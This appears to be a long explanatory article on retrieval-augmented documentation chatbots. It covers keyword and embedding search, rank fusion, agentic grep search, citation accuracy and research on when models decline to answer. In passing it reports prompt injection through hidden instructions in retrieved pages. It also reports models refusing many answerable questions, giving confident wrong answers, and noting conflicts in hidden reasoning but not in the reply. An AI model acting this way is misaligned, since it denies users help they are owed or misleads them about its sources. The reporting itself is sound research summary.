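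BM25 is therefore good at finding function names, error codes and settings, which embeddings handle badly. But if the developer asks about "duplicate emails" instead, the same passage scores zero, since it contains neither word. BM25 also ignores word order, and how well it matches exact names depends on how the software splits text into words. Many programs split at hyphens, which turns the flag `--no-retry` into "no" and "retry", two words that appear all over the documentation. A builder whose users search for flags should check this before concluding that BM25 itself is at fault. BM25 is also no better than embeddings at telling two versions of a manual apart, because the function name occurs about equally often in both.

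### Combining two rankings

Embedding search and keyword search fail on different questions, so many builders run both, an approach called *hybrid search*. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a system that helps agents find the right tool in a company's collection. Its keyword search, BM25, reliably finds the tool named `create_pull_request`, and its embedding search finds the same tool for a user who types "open a new GitHub PR".

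The two sets of scores are not comparable, since a cosine never exceeds 1 and a BM25 score has no fixed upper limit. The most common way round this is *reciprocal rank fusion*, which discards the scores and uses only each passage's position in the two lists:

```
RRF(passage)  =  1 / (60 + rank in keyword list)
               + 1 / (60 + rank in embedding list)
```

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of a passage that ranks third by keywords and seventh by embeddings, which scores 1/63 + 1/67, or 0.0308. A passage ranked first on both lists scores 0.0328. A passage missing from one list gets nothing for that list.

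Under that last rule, a passage that comes first in one list and is missing from the other scores 1/61, or 0.0164. The tool-finding system returns five results but takes 15 from each search, so that a passage in tenth place on one list and second on the other still has a chance. The worst score for a passage on both lists is then 2/75, or 0.0267, so every passage that both searches return ranks above every passage that only one returns. If a developer pastes in an error code and only the keyword search finds the page that explains it, that page ranks below all the passages that both searches found, and may fall out of the top five.

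Chauhan and Agarwal (2026), in *The Fusion Tax*, measured how often combining does this kind of damage. They tested three ways of combining the lists on seven collections covering subjects such as finance, medicine and scientific claims. The best method rescaled the two scores to a common range and averaged them, giving more weight to the embeddings. With the embedding model they used for most of the analysis, it beat embedding search alone on average in every collection. But on 13% to 48% of the questions, depending on the collection, it ranked the relevant documents lower than whichever search did better on that question, and on 8% to 21% it did worse than embeddings alone. The losses were most likely when only one search had found anything relevant, as expected from the arithmetic above.

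Reciprocal rank fusion hurt results more than the weighted average did wherever embedding search was clearly the stronger of the two search methods being combined. It beat embedding search alone only where the two were about equal. Yet when Chauhan and Agarwal checked the documentation in September 2026, Elasticsearch, Azure AI Search and LangChain's combining tool all recommended it or offered it as the only choice. In most cases the relevant documents moved down but stayed within the first ten results. The drop therefore matters much more when a chatbot gives the model three passages than when it gives ten.

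None of the seven collections was software documentation, where questions contain many exact names and keyword search might help more. *FreshStack* (Thakur, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested that kind of text, using Stack Overflow questions about LangChain, Angular, Laravel, the Godot game engine and the YOLO image-recognition models to search code and documentation from GitHub. It combined BM25 with three embedding models. In one test, GPT-4o first broke each question into smaller ones. For the LangChain questions, the first 20 results then covered 61% of the facts needed for a good answer with the best single method, and 71% with the combination. Coverage rose from 71% to 82% for Angular but hardly changed for Godot. Combining the methods therefore looks worthwhile for software documentation, but the gain isn't guaranteed, so a builder should first test keyword and embedding search separately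 on real questions.

### Re-scoring by a second model

An embedding model processes the passage before anyone asks a question, so, unlike a *re-scorer* (engineers say "reranker"), it cannot take the question into account. The most common kind of re-scorer, a cross-encoder, takes the question and one passage together as a single text and returns a score for how well they match. It can detect that a passage with all the right words is about `send_stream` when the question was about `send_batch`.

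Re-scoring is slow because the program has to run the model afresh for every pair of question and passage. Builders therefore use it only on a shortlist, so it cannot recover a passage that the first search missed. One of the systems in *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (2026) fetches 50 candidates with hybrid search, re-scores them and keeps ten.

Re-scoring does not always improve results. Thakur and colleagues found no gain on two of their five topics. On the three collections where Chauhan and Agarwal's re-scorer improved results overall, it repaired the results for 71% to 90% of the questions that combining had hurt, but it also hurt other questions. The share of questions that came out worse than with embeddings alone fell by a third on one of these collections and did not fall on the other two.

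| Method | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | Questions in different words from the page, such as "duplicate emails" for "some may arrive twice" | Exact names, such as one error code among many similar ones or a rarely used flag |
| BM25 | Function names, error codes and flags, if the index keeps them whole | Synonyms and paraphrases |
| Both, combined by rank | Passages that both searches rate fairly well | Some passages that only one search finds |
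| Re-scoring a shortlist | Passages with the right words about the wrong function | Anything that is not on the shortlist |

### Letting an agent search

A programmer new to a project usually searches in several steps rather than relying on one ranked list. She searches for a likely name with `grep`, a command that prints every line containing a given string or pattern, opens the file, finds another name there and searches for that. In *agentic search*, a language model does the same with search tools.

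An agent asked why customers get the same email twice might search the Mailwren manual for "duplicate" and find nothing. It then tries "twice", which leads to the `send_batch` page. There it reads a warning that every message needs an id when retries are on, and it searches for "id" to find out how to set one. Trying another word gets around the main weakness of keyword search. Because the agent opens the page and reads the warning under its own heading, it no longer matters how a builder split the page.

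However, each step takes time and adds text to the model's working text. Directory listings, long pages and failed searches accumulate, and models answer less accurately as irrelevant material builds up. Some designs therefore use a *sub-agent*, a separate run of the model that searches and returns only a summary to the main agent.

### Why LangChain and Mintlify changed course

LangChain replaced its documentation assistant in November 2025. Bush names three problems with the old version, which retrieved passages from a vector store. Splitting the documentation into passages removed headings and context, so the assistant would tell users to set `streaming=True` without explaining when or why. The documentation changed several times a day, and each change meant splitting, embedding and uploading it again. The citations were too vague for users to check.

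The new assistant retrieves whole pages through a search service from Mintlify, which hosts the documentation. For support articles, it scans a list of titles and opens the most promising ones. It is limited to four to six tool calls and is instructed to judge after each search whether the results are enough. A slower mode, which takes one to three minutes on hard questions, also searches the source code with `ripgrep` and uses separate sub-agents for the documentation, the articles and the code. LangChain had first given all the tools to a single agent, which collected so many pages and code snippets that its answers became bloated or left out the main point.

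Bush's complaints are mostly about how LangChain had built its index. Putting headings on each passage would have kept some of the context, storing the page address would have made the citations precise, and content hashes would have cut much of the re-indexing. In the same rebuild, LangChain also added the support articles and let the model search repeatedly, and Bush publishes no accuracy figures for either version. The account shows that a company experienced with vector stores found the new design easier to run and preferred its answers, but not how much of the improvement came from dropping embeddings.

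LangChain may still rely on embeddings indirectly, because its queries go to Mintlify. Bush writes that the new agent does not retrieve by similarity scores, but Sumesh (2026), in *How we built a virtual filesystem for our Assistant*, reports that Mintlify keeps its customers' documentation in a Chroma vector store, already split into passages, to power its search.

Sumesh's March 2026 article describes Mintlify's own assistant, which could retrieve only passages that matched the question. It failed when the answer was spread over several pages, or when the user needed exact syntax that was not in the top-ranked passages. Mintlify wanted the assistant to explore the documentation with file commands, as a coding agent explores a project. The obvious way was to give each conversation a small virtual computer with a copy of the files, but the slowest tenth of these took 46 seconds or more to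 start. Mintlify roughly estimated that this would also have cost more than $70,000 a year at 850,000 conversations a month.

Mintlify instead wrote a program that imitates a file system on top of the existing database. To the agent, each page looks like a file and each section like a folder. When the agent lists a folder, the program reads from a list of pages in memory. When the agent opens a page, the program fetches all passages with that page's label and joins them in order. For `grep`, it first searches the database for passages that contain the string, then runs the exact search on those pages alone. Start-up time fell to about a tenth of a second, and the extra computing cost per conversation fell to almost nothing. Before the agent gets the list of pages, the program removes those the user isn't allowed to open. It also blocks all attempts to change a file.

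The design reuses the passages and labels from the index but not the embeddings, so splitting pages into passages can still cause errors. If passages overlapped, the rejoined page would repeat text. The first step of `grep` could miss a string split between two passages, because neither contains all of it. Sumesh says the assistant handles more than 30,000 conversations a day but reports no test of whether its answers improved, so the figures support only the claim that file commands can be fast and cheap.

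### Two comparisons that point in opposite directions

Controlled comparisons began to appear in 2026. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems on 720 questions from SWE-QA about 15 open-source Python projects, the largest of which has more than 800,000 lines of code. One system was an agent that could search an embedding index, which returned ten passages at a time, look up the project's structure and open files. The other had no index, and its planning agent gave the searching to a sub-agent, which used `grep` and similar commands and sent back a summary. The study tested four models in each role, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers. Three engineers checked 800 of the answers and agreed with its grading 84% of the time.

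The agent with the index answered 65.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 46.2% for the planner with its sub-agent. A correct answer cost $0.32 with the index and $0.74 without it, and building the index for all 15 projects cost less than a dollar. The agent with the index did better with every model, but most of the 19-point overall gap came from Gemini 3 Flash, where the difference was almost 50 points. With the other three models it was between 6 and 11.

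Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues also found that in 41.8% of the failures without an index, the planner and the sub-agent had not worked together properly, for example because the summary was useless or the planner failed to use it. In 91% of these cases, the agent still gave a fluent and confident answer, so a user would have had no sign that anything was wrong. These breakdowns explain much of the gap between the two designs but not all of it. Even if each one had become a correct answer, the design without an index would have answered only about 61% of questions correctly. It also failed by looping endlessly or never reaching the right file. In more than half of its failures, the agent with the index never found the right code.

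Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, reached the opposite result on different material. They asked 116 questions about long chat histories, such as what a user had said she preferred or when something had happened. They tested five models in four agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, using either `grep` or embedding search with a re-scorer. When the results went straight into the model's working text, `grep` won in all ten combinations, by 1.7 to 23.3 points. When the program wrote the results to a file that the agent had to open, embedding search won in five of the ten. This change alone lowered GPT-5.4's score in Codex with `grep` from 93.1% to 55.2%.

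There are two reasons to treat the ten wins with caution. Five of the ten combinations used the Chronos program, which supplies 15 results from an embedding search before the agent starts, so those `grep` runs did not rely on `grep` alone. Sen and colleagues also ran a later experiment that varied the amount of irrelevant chat, and one of its settings used the full histories, as the main experiment had. Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's command-line program scored 81.9% with `grep` and 75.0% with embeddings in the main experiment, but 78.5% and 89.7% in the later one. If scores can differ this much between two runs of what looks like the same setting, a lead of a few points is weak evidence that one search method is better.

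Both results can still hold, because the studies compared different things. Sen and colleagues changed only the search tool. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues also added a planner and a hand-off, so their study does not test `grep` against embeddings. The winner in their study was also an agent that searched repeatedly and opened files, and file reading made up 43% of its tool calls, about the same share as index searches. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues also mention SWE-Explore, another 2026 benchmark, in which agents that explored the code without a sub-agent did better than conventional retrieval at finding the lines that needed changing.

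The material being searched also matters. Sen and colleagues point out that the answers in their chat histories are often literal dates, counts or phrases, which `grep` finds easily once the agent tries the right word, and they don't claim that it is better in general. A question about how a program enforces a rule may share no word with the code that does so. Software documentation, which neither study tested, has both exact names in its reference pages and explanations in its guides. The SWE-QA questions also used fixed copies of the code, which favours an index. On a project that changes by the hour, `grep` reads the current files, while an index may lag behind.

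How these results apply to LangChain's assistant depends on the mode. Its slower mode uses sub-agents built with the same LangChain library as the losing design in the SWE-QA study, so it may be open to the same silent breakdowns. The fast default mode uses a single agent, so it has no hand-offs that could fail. The models in the study are several generations old, and newer ones may hand over work more reliably.

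### Using both

Neither study gave one agent both tools, as Cursor's assistant has. Cursor says the assistant uses `grep` when a request names a function or quotes an error message, and embedding search when the request describes a behaviour, often followed by `grep` to fill in the details. *Improving agent with semantic search* (Jain, 2025) reports that, in Cursor's own tests on questions about code with known answers, adding embedding search to `grep` raised accuracy by 12.5% on average, and by 6.5% to 23.5% depending on the model. Cursor built the test and trained the embedding model itself, partly on records of earlier agent sessions, so a builder using an off-the-shelf embedding model might gain less.

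The effect on daily work was much smaller. In an experiment with Cursor's users, people kept 0.3% more of the agent's code when embedding search was available, and 2.6% more in projects with at least 1,000 files. Without it, dissatisfied follow-up requests rose by 2.2%. Many requests need no search, which dilutes the effect. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports that tasks took 2% less time, with no change in quality.

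Developers who use coding agents often know the names in their own project, and `grep` needs little more than a name. People who ask a documentation chatbot are more likely to be new to the software and to describe a problem in their own words, so embedding search probably helps them more than these figures suggest.

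## Writing, citing and refusing an answer

After the search, the chatbot's program puts together the *prompt*, the text that the language model reads before it writes. A prompt usually contains the builder's standing instructions, the retrieved passages with their addresses, the conversation so far and the new question. For Mailwren, the invented library, a short one could look like this:

```
INSTRUCTIONS
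Answer questions about Mailwren from the passages below.
After each claim, put the number of the passage that supports it.
If the passages do not contain the answer, say so.
```

PASSAGES
[1] mailwren/3.2/reference, section send_batch
    retry: how often to try again after a failure. Default 0.
    If retry is above 0, give every message an id, or some
    may arrive twice.
[2] mailwren/3.2/reference, section send_stream
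    retry: how often to try again after a failure. Default 5.

CONVERSATION SO FAR
The user runs Mailwren 3.2 and has set retry to 2.

QUESTION
Why does send_batch deliver some messages twice?
```

A good answer would tell the user to give every message an id, and would cite passage 1.

The instructions that builders give their models differ mainly in what they allow when the retrieved passages do not fully answer the question. Ericsson told its model to answer only from the retrieved text. The citation experiment in *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) let the model answer from memory as long as it left out the citation. The template in *VeriCite* (2025) requires at least one citation in every sentence, so the model cannot write a sentence that no passage supports without breaking the rule or adding a false citation.

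The capitalised headings in the specimen help a human reader more than they constrain the model. The software turns the whole prompt into one sequence of tokens, and the model computes each token of its answer from everything before it. Chat models have special markers that separate the builder's instructions from the user's message, but these are tokens in the same sequence, and the model has only learned from examples to treat the text after them differently. In the prompt that van Dort and Heuss print, the document is in the same part as the user's question. Because everything is in one sequence, the model can use a passage to interpret a question, but it may also follow an instruction that someone has hidden in a page.

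### Found, sufficient, faithful and true

Suppose Mailwren 3.3 raised the default for `retry` in `send_batch` from 0 to 3, but the index still holds only the 3.2 manual. When a user of 3.3 asks for the default, the search finds the right section and the model correctly repeats the value given there, which is 0. This answer is *faithful*, because it says only what the passage supports, but it is false. If the model had ignored the passage and answered "3" from memory, the answer would have been true but unfaithful. Builders therefore need a separate measure for each step.

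| What to check | Usual measure | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the search find the right passage? | Recall at k: the share of the relevant passages that appear among the first k results | The passage may answer only half of the question |
| Do the passages suffice? | The share of questions for which a grader, who sees only the question and the passages, finds enough for an answer | The passages may be out of date |
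| Is the answer faithful? | The share of its statements that the passages support | The answer may leave out something important |
| Is the answer true? | The share of answers that match a reference answer | The model may have answered from memory |

At TREC, a yearly conference where research teams run their search systems on the same questions, human graders score each passage's relevance from 0 to 4 by how many parts of a question it answers (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). They also list the key facts a good answer should contain and count how many the answer covers, which catches omissions that a faithfulness score does not measure.

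*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study mostly by Google researchers, gives the standard definition of sufficiency. Passages are sufficient if they support some plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is correct. Contradictory passages are insufficient unless something in them settles which answer applies. Two Mailwren manuals with different defaults are therefore sufficient only if they have version labels and the user has named her version.

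*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes the usual faithfulness score, from a set of measures called RAGAS, as the share of an answer's statements that the passages support. An answer with three supported statements out of four scores 0.75. Mala, Gezici and Giannotti, in *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, call an unsupported statement a faithfulness hallucination, to distinguish it from a statement that contradicts established facts.

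Models can answer poorly even when the search usually finds the right passage. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft, using the game's wiki as the collection. For 91% of the answerable questions, the search returned the passage with the answer among its first five results, but the models' answers earned only 68.5% of the available marks on average.

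### Checking the graders

Builders mostly leave the grading to another language model, because people are slow and expensive. The grades are only as reliable as that model. Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and passages by hand, judging whether the passages contained enough information to answer the question, and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with 93% of their labels. Checking whether the correct answer appeared in the passages matched 81%, and that method requires knowing the answer in advance.

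Judging whether a cited passage supports a sentence is harder. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and GPT-4o's verdicts on whether a passage gave full, partial or no support. The verdicts matched 56% of the time, and 72% when the people saw GPT-4o's verdict first, though some of that rise probably comes from the verdict swaying them. Another person then re-assessed 537 of the sentence-passage pairs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, this person's agreement was 0.27 with GPT-4o and 0.07 with the original human graders, so the human verdicts are themselves an unreliable standard.

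Comparing whole answers adds more noise. In *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026) had a model choose between their system's reports and a baseline's on 20 topics. Their system won 17.5% of the comparisons with GPT-5.6-Sol as judge, 25% with GPT-5.6-Terra and 45% with GPT-5.6-Luna, with nothing else changed.

A builder can also overrate a chatbot's citations by grading them with the same kind of check that filtered them. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) describes a team that filtered out weak citations before submitting its answers to two TREC tasks. In one task, an automatic grader that worked much like the filter scored citation support at 0.97 to 0.99. In the other, human graders scored the team's variants at 0.59 to 0.80. The tasks differed, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the grader, but a near-perfect score from a grader that resembles the filter is weak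 evidence that the citations are sound.

### When the passages do not suffice

Ideally, a model answers when it can and otherwise says that it doesn't know. Joren and colleagues tested how closely four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, met this ideal on about 1,450 questions from three public sets. A model used as a grader judged whether the passages supplied with each question were sufficient to answer it. In one set, whose questions require combining several facts, the passages were insufficient for 55% of the questions.

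When the retrieved passages didn't contain enough information to answer a question, the models tended to answer wrongly more often than they declined, especially if the question needed several facts. Retrieval also made them decline less overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without passages and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Part of that drop is intended, since the passages made many of the questions answerable. The rest comes from questions that the models had declined without passages and answered wrongly with them.

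If a chatbot declines whenever the passages don't contain enough information, it also withholds answers that would have been correct. The models were still right on 35% to 62% of such questions. Sometimes they knew the answer from training, sometimes the passages supplied a missing piece, and on yes-or-no questions a guess has a good chance of being right.

The *DeclineCraft* study, from October 2026, covers newer models and isolates the questions that they ought to decline. The search collection is the Minecraft wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025, and the 300 unanswerable questions concern things that the wiki described only later, such as how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The search returns pages on leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, which look relevant but don't help. Gemma 4 31B said that the passages did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B said that copper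 horse armour was "not a recognized item in the game" and therefore gave 0 points. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro count only Gemma's reply as correct, because an old wiki cannot show that something does not exist today. A chatbot that made Qwen's mistake with outdated software documentation would tell a user that a new function doesn't exist.

Without retrieval, the models correctly declined 17% of the unanswerable questions on average. With one search they declined 56%, denied that the thing in question existed in 14% of cases, and tried to answer most of the rest. When the models could judge the results and search up to twice more, correct refusals fell to 46%, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. Retrieving ten passages instead of five also lowered refusals, as did adding query rewriting and a re-scorer, for all 12 models tested that way. A better search finds passages that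 look more relevant but still don't contain the answer. After one search, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after searching again it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes.

This should worry builders who have moved to agents, since LangChain's new assistant also judges after each search whether it has enough information. However, the models in the test were told to judge whether the passages were sufficient, not whether to answer at all, so a better instruction might undo some of the damage. Neither larger nor newer models declined more reliably. With one search, Gemma 4 31B got 83% of the refusals right, Gemini 3 Flash 71%, GPT-4.1 mini 33% and Qwen3-Next 13%. The test did not include the strongest commercial models of 2026.

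### When a passage contradicts the model's memory

Sometimes the passages contain an answer that differs from what the model learned in training. The model has no built-in step that compares the two. Training and the passage make different continuations more likely, and the answer follows the stronger influence.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested whether models follow a passage that conflicts with their own answer. They used 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news, and altered the answer in the accompanying passage by small or large amounts. One question asked for a drug's maximum daily dose, which is 30 mg. Without a passage, GPT-4o wrongly answered 20. It answered 30 with the correct passage and 45 with one altered to 45, but went back to 20 with one altered to 300. Across the questions, models were less likely to follow a passage the further it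 was from their own answer, and more likely to follow it the less sure they had been of that answer.

When a model's memory and a retrieved passage disagree, either can be wrong. When memory was right and the passage wrong, GPT-4o repeated the passage's error 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When the passage was right and memory wrong, both stuck to memory about 4% of the time. A documentation chatbot makes the first error when it repeats an outdated page, and the second when it describes a function as it worked before the developers changed it. Instructing the model to trust the passages more should reduce the second error but increase the first.

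Newer models still follow wrong passages, mostly without comment. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models. They chose 86 questions in psychology, economics and health that every model reliably answered correctly, and for each had a model write a document arguing for a plausible wrong answer. On these questions, the models usually adopted the document's answer. They resisted mainly in an older test set whose documents are blatantly false. Across all test sets, only about a third of replies mentioned any conflict. Gemini and the open models often mentioned it in their hidden reasoning but not in the reply.

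In a second experiment with realistic writing tasks, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. Outdated manual pages are among the most plausible wrong documents. However, Luo and colleagues gave the models no standing instructions, and an instruction to report contradictions might help.

Passages can also contradict each other, for example when they come from two versions of a manual. *MillStone* (2025) summarises a study that used 533,000 pairs of claims and evidence, in which larger models favoured whichever evidence came later. The answer could therefore depend on the order in which a program lists the Mailwren 3.2 and 3.3 pages. One remedy is to have the model give an answer for each source. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites work from 2024 that argued for this and found that models rarely do it.

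### Where citations come from

In most chatbots, the model writes citations as it goes, producing numbers such as [1] that the program turns into links. Other systems let the model finish and then search for a passage that matches each sentence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) points out that citations added afterwards cannot show where the answer came from.

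Citations that the model writes itself don't guarantee that the cited passage supports the claim either, since the model predicts the citation number like any other word. Van Dort and Heuss studied Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, by swapping parts of its computation between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the main factors. A model that works this way could easily write that `send_batch` retries five times by default and cite passage 2 of the specimen, which contains the words "retry" and "Default 5" but describes `send_stream`.

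Wallat and colleagues tested for the same habit in Command R+, a larger model that Cohere trained to cite sources. They had the model answer questions with citations, pasted short phrases it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", into other documents without context, and asked again. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was a random one, 57% when it was on the topic but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. They take this as a sign that the model often settles on an answer first and then looks for matching words. They concede that the test assumes the pasted phrase did not itself change how the model reached its answer.

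Readers care more about whether the cited page supports the sentence. In the TREC 2024 comparison, people working from scratch checked 6,742 sentences from 45 systems against the first passage that each sentence cited. They found full support for 41%, partial support for 25% and none for 35%. The 35% includes sentences with no citation, so it overstates the rate of bad citations. GPT-4o judged only 18% unsupported, and the person who re-assessed a sample agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original assessors.

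Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues report two scores, precision and recall, to separate missing citations from bad ones. A citation earns 1 point if it fully supports its sentence and 0.5 if it partly supports it. If an answer has three sentences, one with a fully supporting citation, one with a partly supporting citation and one with no citation, it earns 1.5 points. Precision divides the points by the two citations, giving 0.75, and recall divides them by the three sentences, giving 0.5.

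Newer models still have trouble with citations. In Zendel and colleagues' 2026 development tests, mostly with GPT-5.6 models, citation quality averaged 0.17 out of 2, the lowest of six dimensions, though this score came from a model grader and few criteria. Even a correct citation can be hard to use. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that the cited text often includes a lot of irrelevant material or omits something the reader needs to check the claim.

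### What refusing costs

A builder can make a chatbot more or less willing to decline, and the right setting depends on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer costs c. If the chance of being right is p, then:

```
expected value of answering  =  p − (1 − p) × c

answering pays when  p  >  c / (1 + c)
```

If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the chatbot should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 90%.

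Writing the threshold into the instructions does not seem to work. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested this on open models. Adding one line that gave the exact reply for declining raised refusals from 20% to 91% on average. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased refusals, but they fell by less than one percentage point.

Joren and colleagues instead set the threshold for answering outside the model. They used a simple statistical formula to predict wrong answers from the model's own estimate of its chance of being right and a grader's verdict on the passages. They then withheld answers whose predicted risk of being wrong was above a chosen level. This raised the share of correct answers among those the model gave by 2% to 10%. The builder can freely adjust the cut-off.

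In *DeclineCraft*, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly declined 88% of the unanswerable questions with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, against 74% with it on. But it also declined 21% of the answerable ones, against 4%. On the test's 1,000 questions, switching reasoning off produced about 42 more correct refusals and a loss equivalent to about 90 correct answers. By the formula above, that is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as a right one does good. This comparison leaves out the wrong answers to answerable questions that the setting also avoids. Training a model to decline has a similar drawback. One small model that its developers trained this way reached 89% correct refusals, up from 36%, but attempted only 44% of the answerable questions.

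Models differ in how many answerable questions they refuse in order to avoid answering unanswerable ones, so it is worth testing several. Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning off, declined nearly as many unanswerable questions as the cautious Gemini while attempting 96% of the answerable ones. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) damaged the passages behind answerable questions, for example by removing a fact or adding a contradiction. By contrast with Gemma, GPT-4o missed only 4% of the cases that called for a refusal but also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered.

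Many questions call for a partial answer. If someone asks how to set retries and schedule a message in Mailwren, whose manual covers only retries, the chatbot should explain retries and say that it found nothing on scheduling. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* notes that earlier tests score a single answer per question, so they show little about how well models give partial answers.

Instructions to decline also work poorly when a wrong answer looks plausible. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on passages that lacked the answer and on passages where researchers had replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one. Telling the models to decline worked well when the answer was missing but poorly when it was wrong. The altered passages still count as sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition, so a model that checks only whether it has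 enough information to answer has no reason to decline.

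## How far retrieval reduces invented answers

Invention is easier to measure in code than in prose, because a researcher can run the code. If a model calls a function that doesn't exist, or passes an argument that a function doesn't accept, the program usually stops with an error. Several teams have therefore given the same models the same programming tasks with and without documentation. On average, documentation helped every model family they tried, often a great deal, but many errors remained even when the model was given the right page. Most of these models date from 2023 or 2024 and are weak by present standards, so the sizes of the gains are at best a rough guide to how much documentation helps current models.

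### What documentation adds

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, tested 1,017 functions from four less common Python libraries, such as Polars, which handles large tables of data. Each library is imported by fewer than 100,000 code files on GitHub, compared with more than 5 million for pandas, the usual tool for the same job as Polars. Each task was a short program with one line missing. The model received the lines before the gap and the expected output, and had to write the missing function call. For example, given the lists 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 and the expected result 5, 7, 9, it should call the library's addition function. The researchers then ran the completed program and compared its output with the expected output.

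Each task had three conditions. In the worst case, the model got no documentation. In the best case, it got only the page for the right function, as if the search were perfect. In the practical case, it got the five pages that BM25 ranked highest. The models were GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and a small DeepSeek model, all from 2024.

The five retrieved pages raised the average success rate by 83% to 220% in relative terms, depending on the library. The 220% gain was on Polars, where success rose from 18% to 59%. The 83% gain was on Ivy, whose functions imitate those of better-known libraries. The models already solved 41% of the Ivy tasks from memory. Even on pandas, which models have seen in millions of files, success rose from 56% to 80%.

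Search errors explain some of the remaining failures. The five retrieved pages fixed the larger Qwen model's answers on 45% of all tasks. The model solved another 12% only when it had the correct page alone, either because BM25 had missed that page or because similar pages returned with it misled the model. In one Polars task that required `starts_with`, BM25 also returned the page for `ends_with`, and the model used that instead. On about 4% of tasks, the model answered correctly from memory but incorrectly with the retrieved pages.

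### How much of the gain is copying

In most of these tests the documentation contained the answer. Chen and colleagues made each task by removing a line from an example on the function's own page, and left the complete example in the pages that BM25 searched. They did this to measure the most that retrieval could achieve, but it meant that a model that received the right page could copy the missing line.

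The design also made the search easier, because the lines before the gap appeared word for word on the page. BM25 put the right page among the first five for 72% to 94% of the tasks, depending on the library and on small errors the researchers added to the pages. A large embedding model from OpenAI did so for 21% to 72%. This is good evidence for keyword search when a coding assistant searches with a piece of code, but weak evidence for questions typed by a person.

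The same caution applies to the finding that examples matter most. When the researchers deleted the code examples from the pages, the larger Qwen model's success fell from 66–82% to 22–39%. Deleting the descriptions made little difference, and deleting the parameter lists slightly improved results. Models also copied errors in the examples. When the researchers added a false prefix to the function names in the examples, GPT-4o mini's success fell by 37%, but the larger Qwen model's fell by only 5%.

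A smaller test is closer to normal use. For 133 Ivy functions that had more than one example, Chen and colleagues stored a different example from the one behind the task. The four models solved 41% to 56% of these tasks without documentation and 66% to 83% with the right page. The gain was still large, but the pages now worked better with the example deleted. The smaller Qwen model solved 66% of the tasks with the example and 78% without it. One task needed the setting `'SAME'`, but the larger Qwen model copied `'VALID'` from the only example on the page. It solved the task after the researchers added four more examples that showed both settings. A model trained to reason step by step before answering did slightly better with the example than without it, so this weakness may matter less in current models.

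In the test most like a chatbot's work, the researchers described Polars tasks in words. BM25 found the right page for only 31% of the tasks, and success rose from 21% to 43%. Even 43% is probably generous, because the stored pages still included the original examples. Documentation teams can help by giving several examples per function, with different settings, because a model that finds only one may copy details that don't apply.

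### Errors that survive the right page

Perfect search would not be enough either. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) left out the search and gave 11 models the relevant text directly. The study used 270 changes to widely used Python libraries, including NumPy, SciPy and pandas, in versions released after December 2023. Developers had dropped 45 functions and named replacements, changed the name, arguments or result of 128 others, and added 97 new ones. The models were GPT-4o mini and ten open models with up to 34 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by today's standards. As far as their makers have said, all 11 had training cutoffs in 2023, so their knowledge of these functions was outdated or missing.

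Each model had to write a short program using the changed function. With only a brief note describing the change, 75% of the programs made some use of it, and 42.55% of those ran. With the official documentation as well, 93% used the change, and 66.36% of those ran. The table instead gives the share of all programs that both used the change and ran, calculated from the counts that Ashik and colleagues published.

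| Kind of change | Note only | Note and documentation | The same, plus reasoning and self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped function with a replacement | 31% | 73% | 78% |
| Altered function | 35% | 50% | 59% |
| New function | 33% | 61% | 73% |
| All changes | 34% | 58% | 67% |

Even these figures flatter the models a little, because a program can run and still do the wrong thing.

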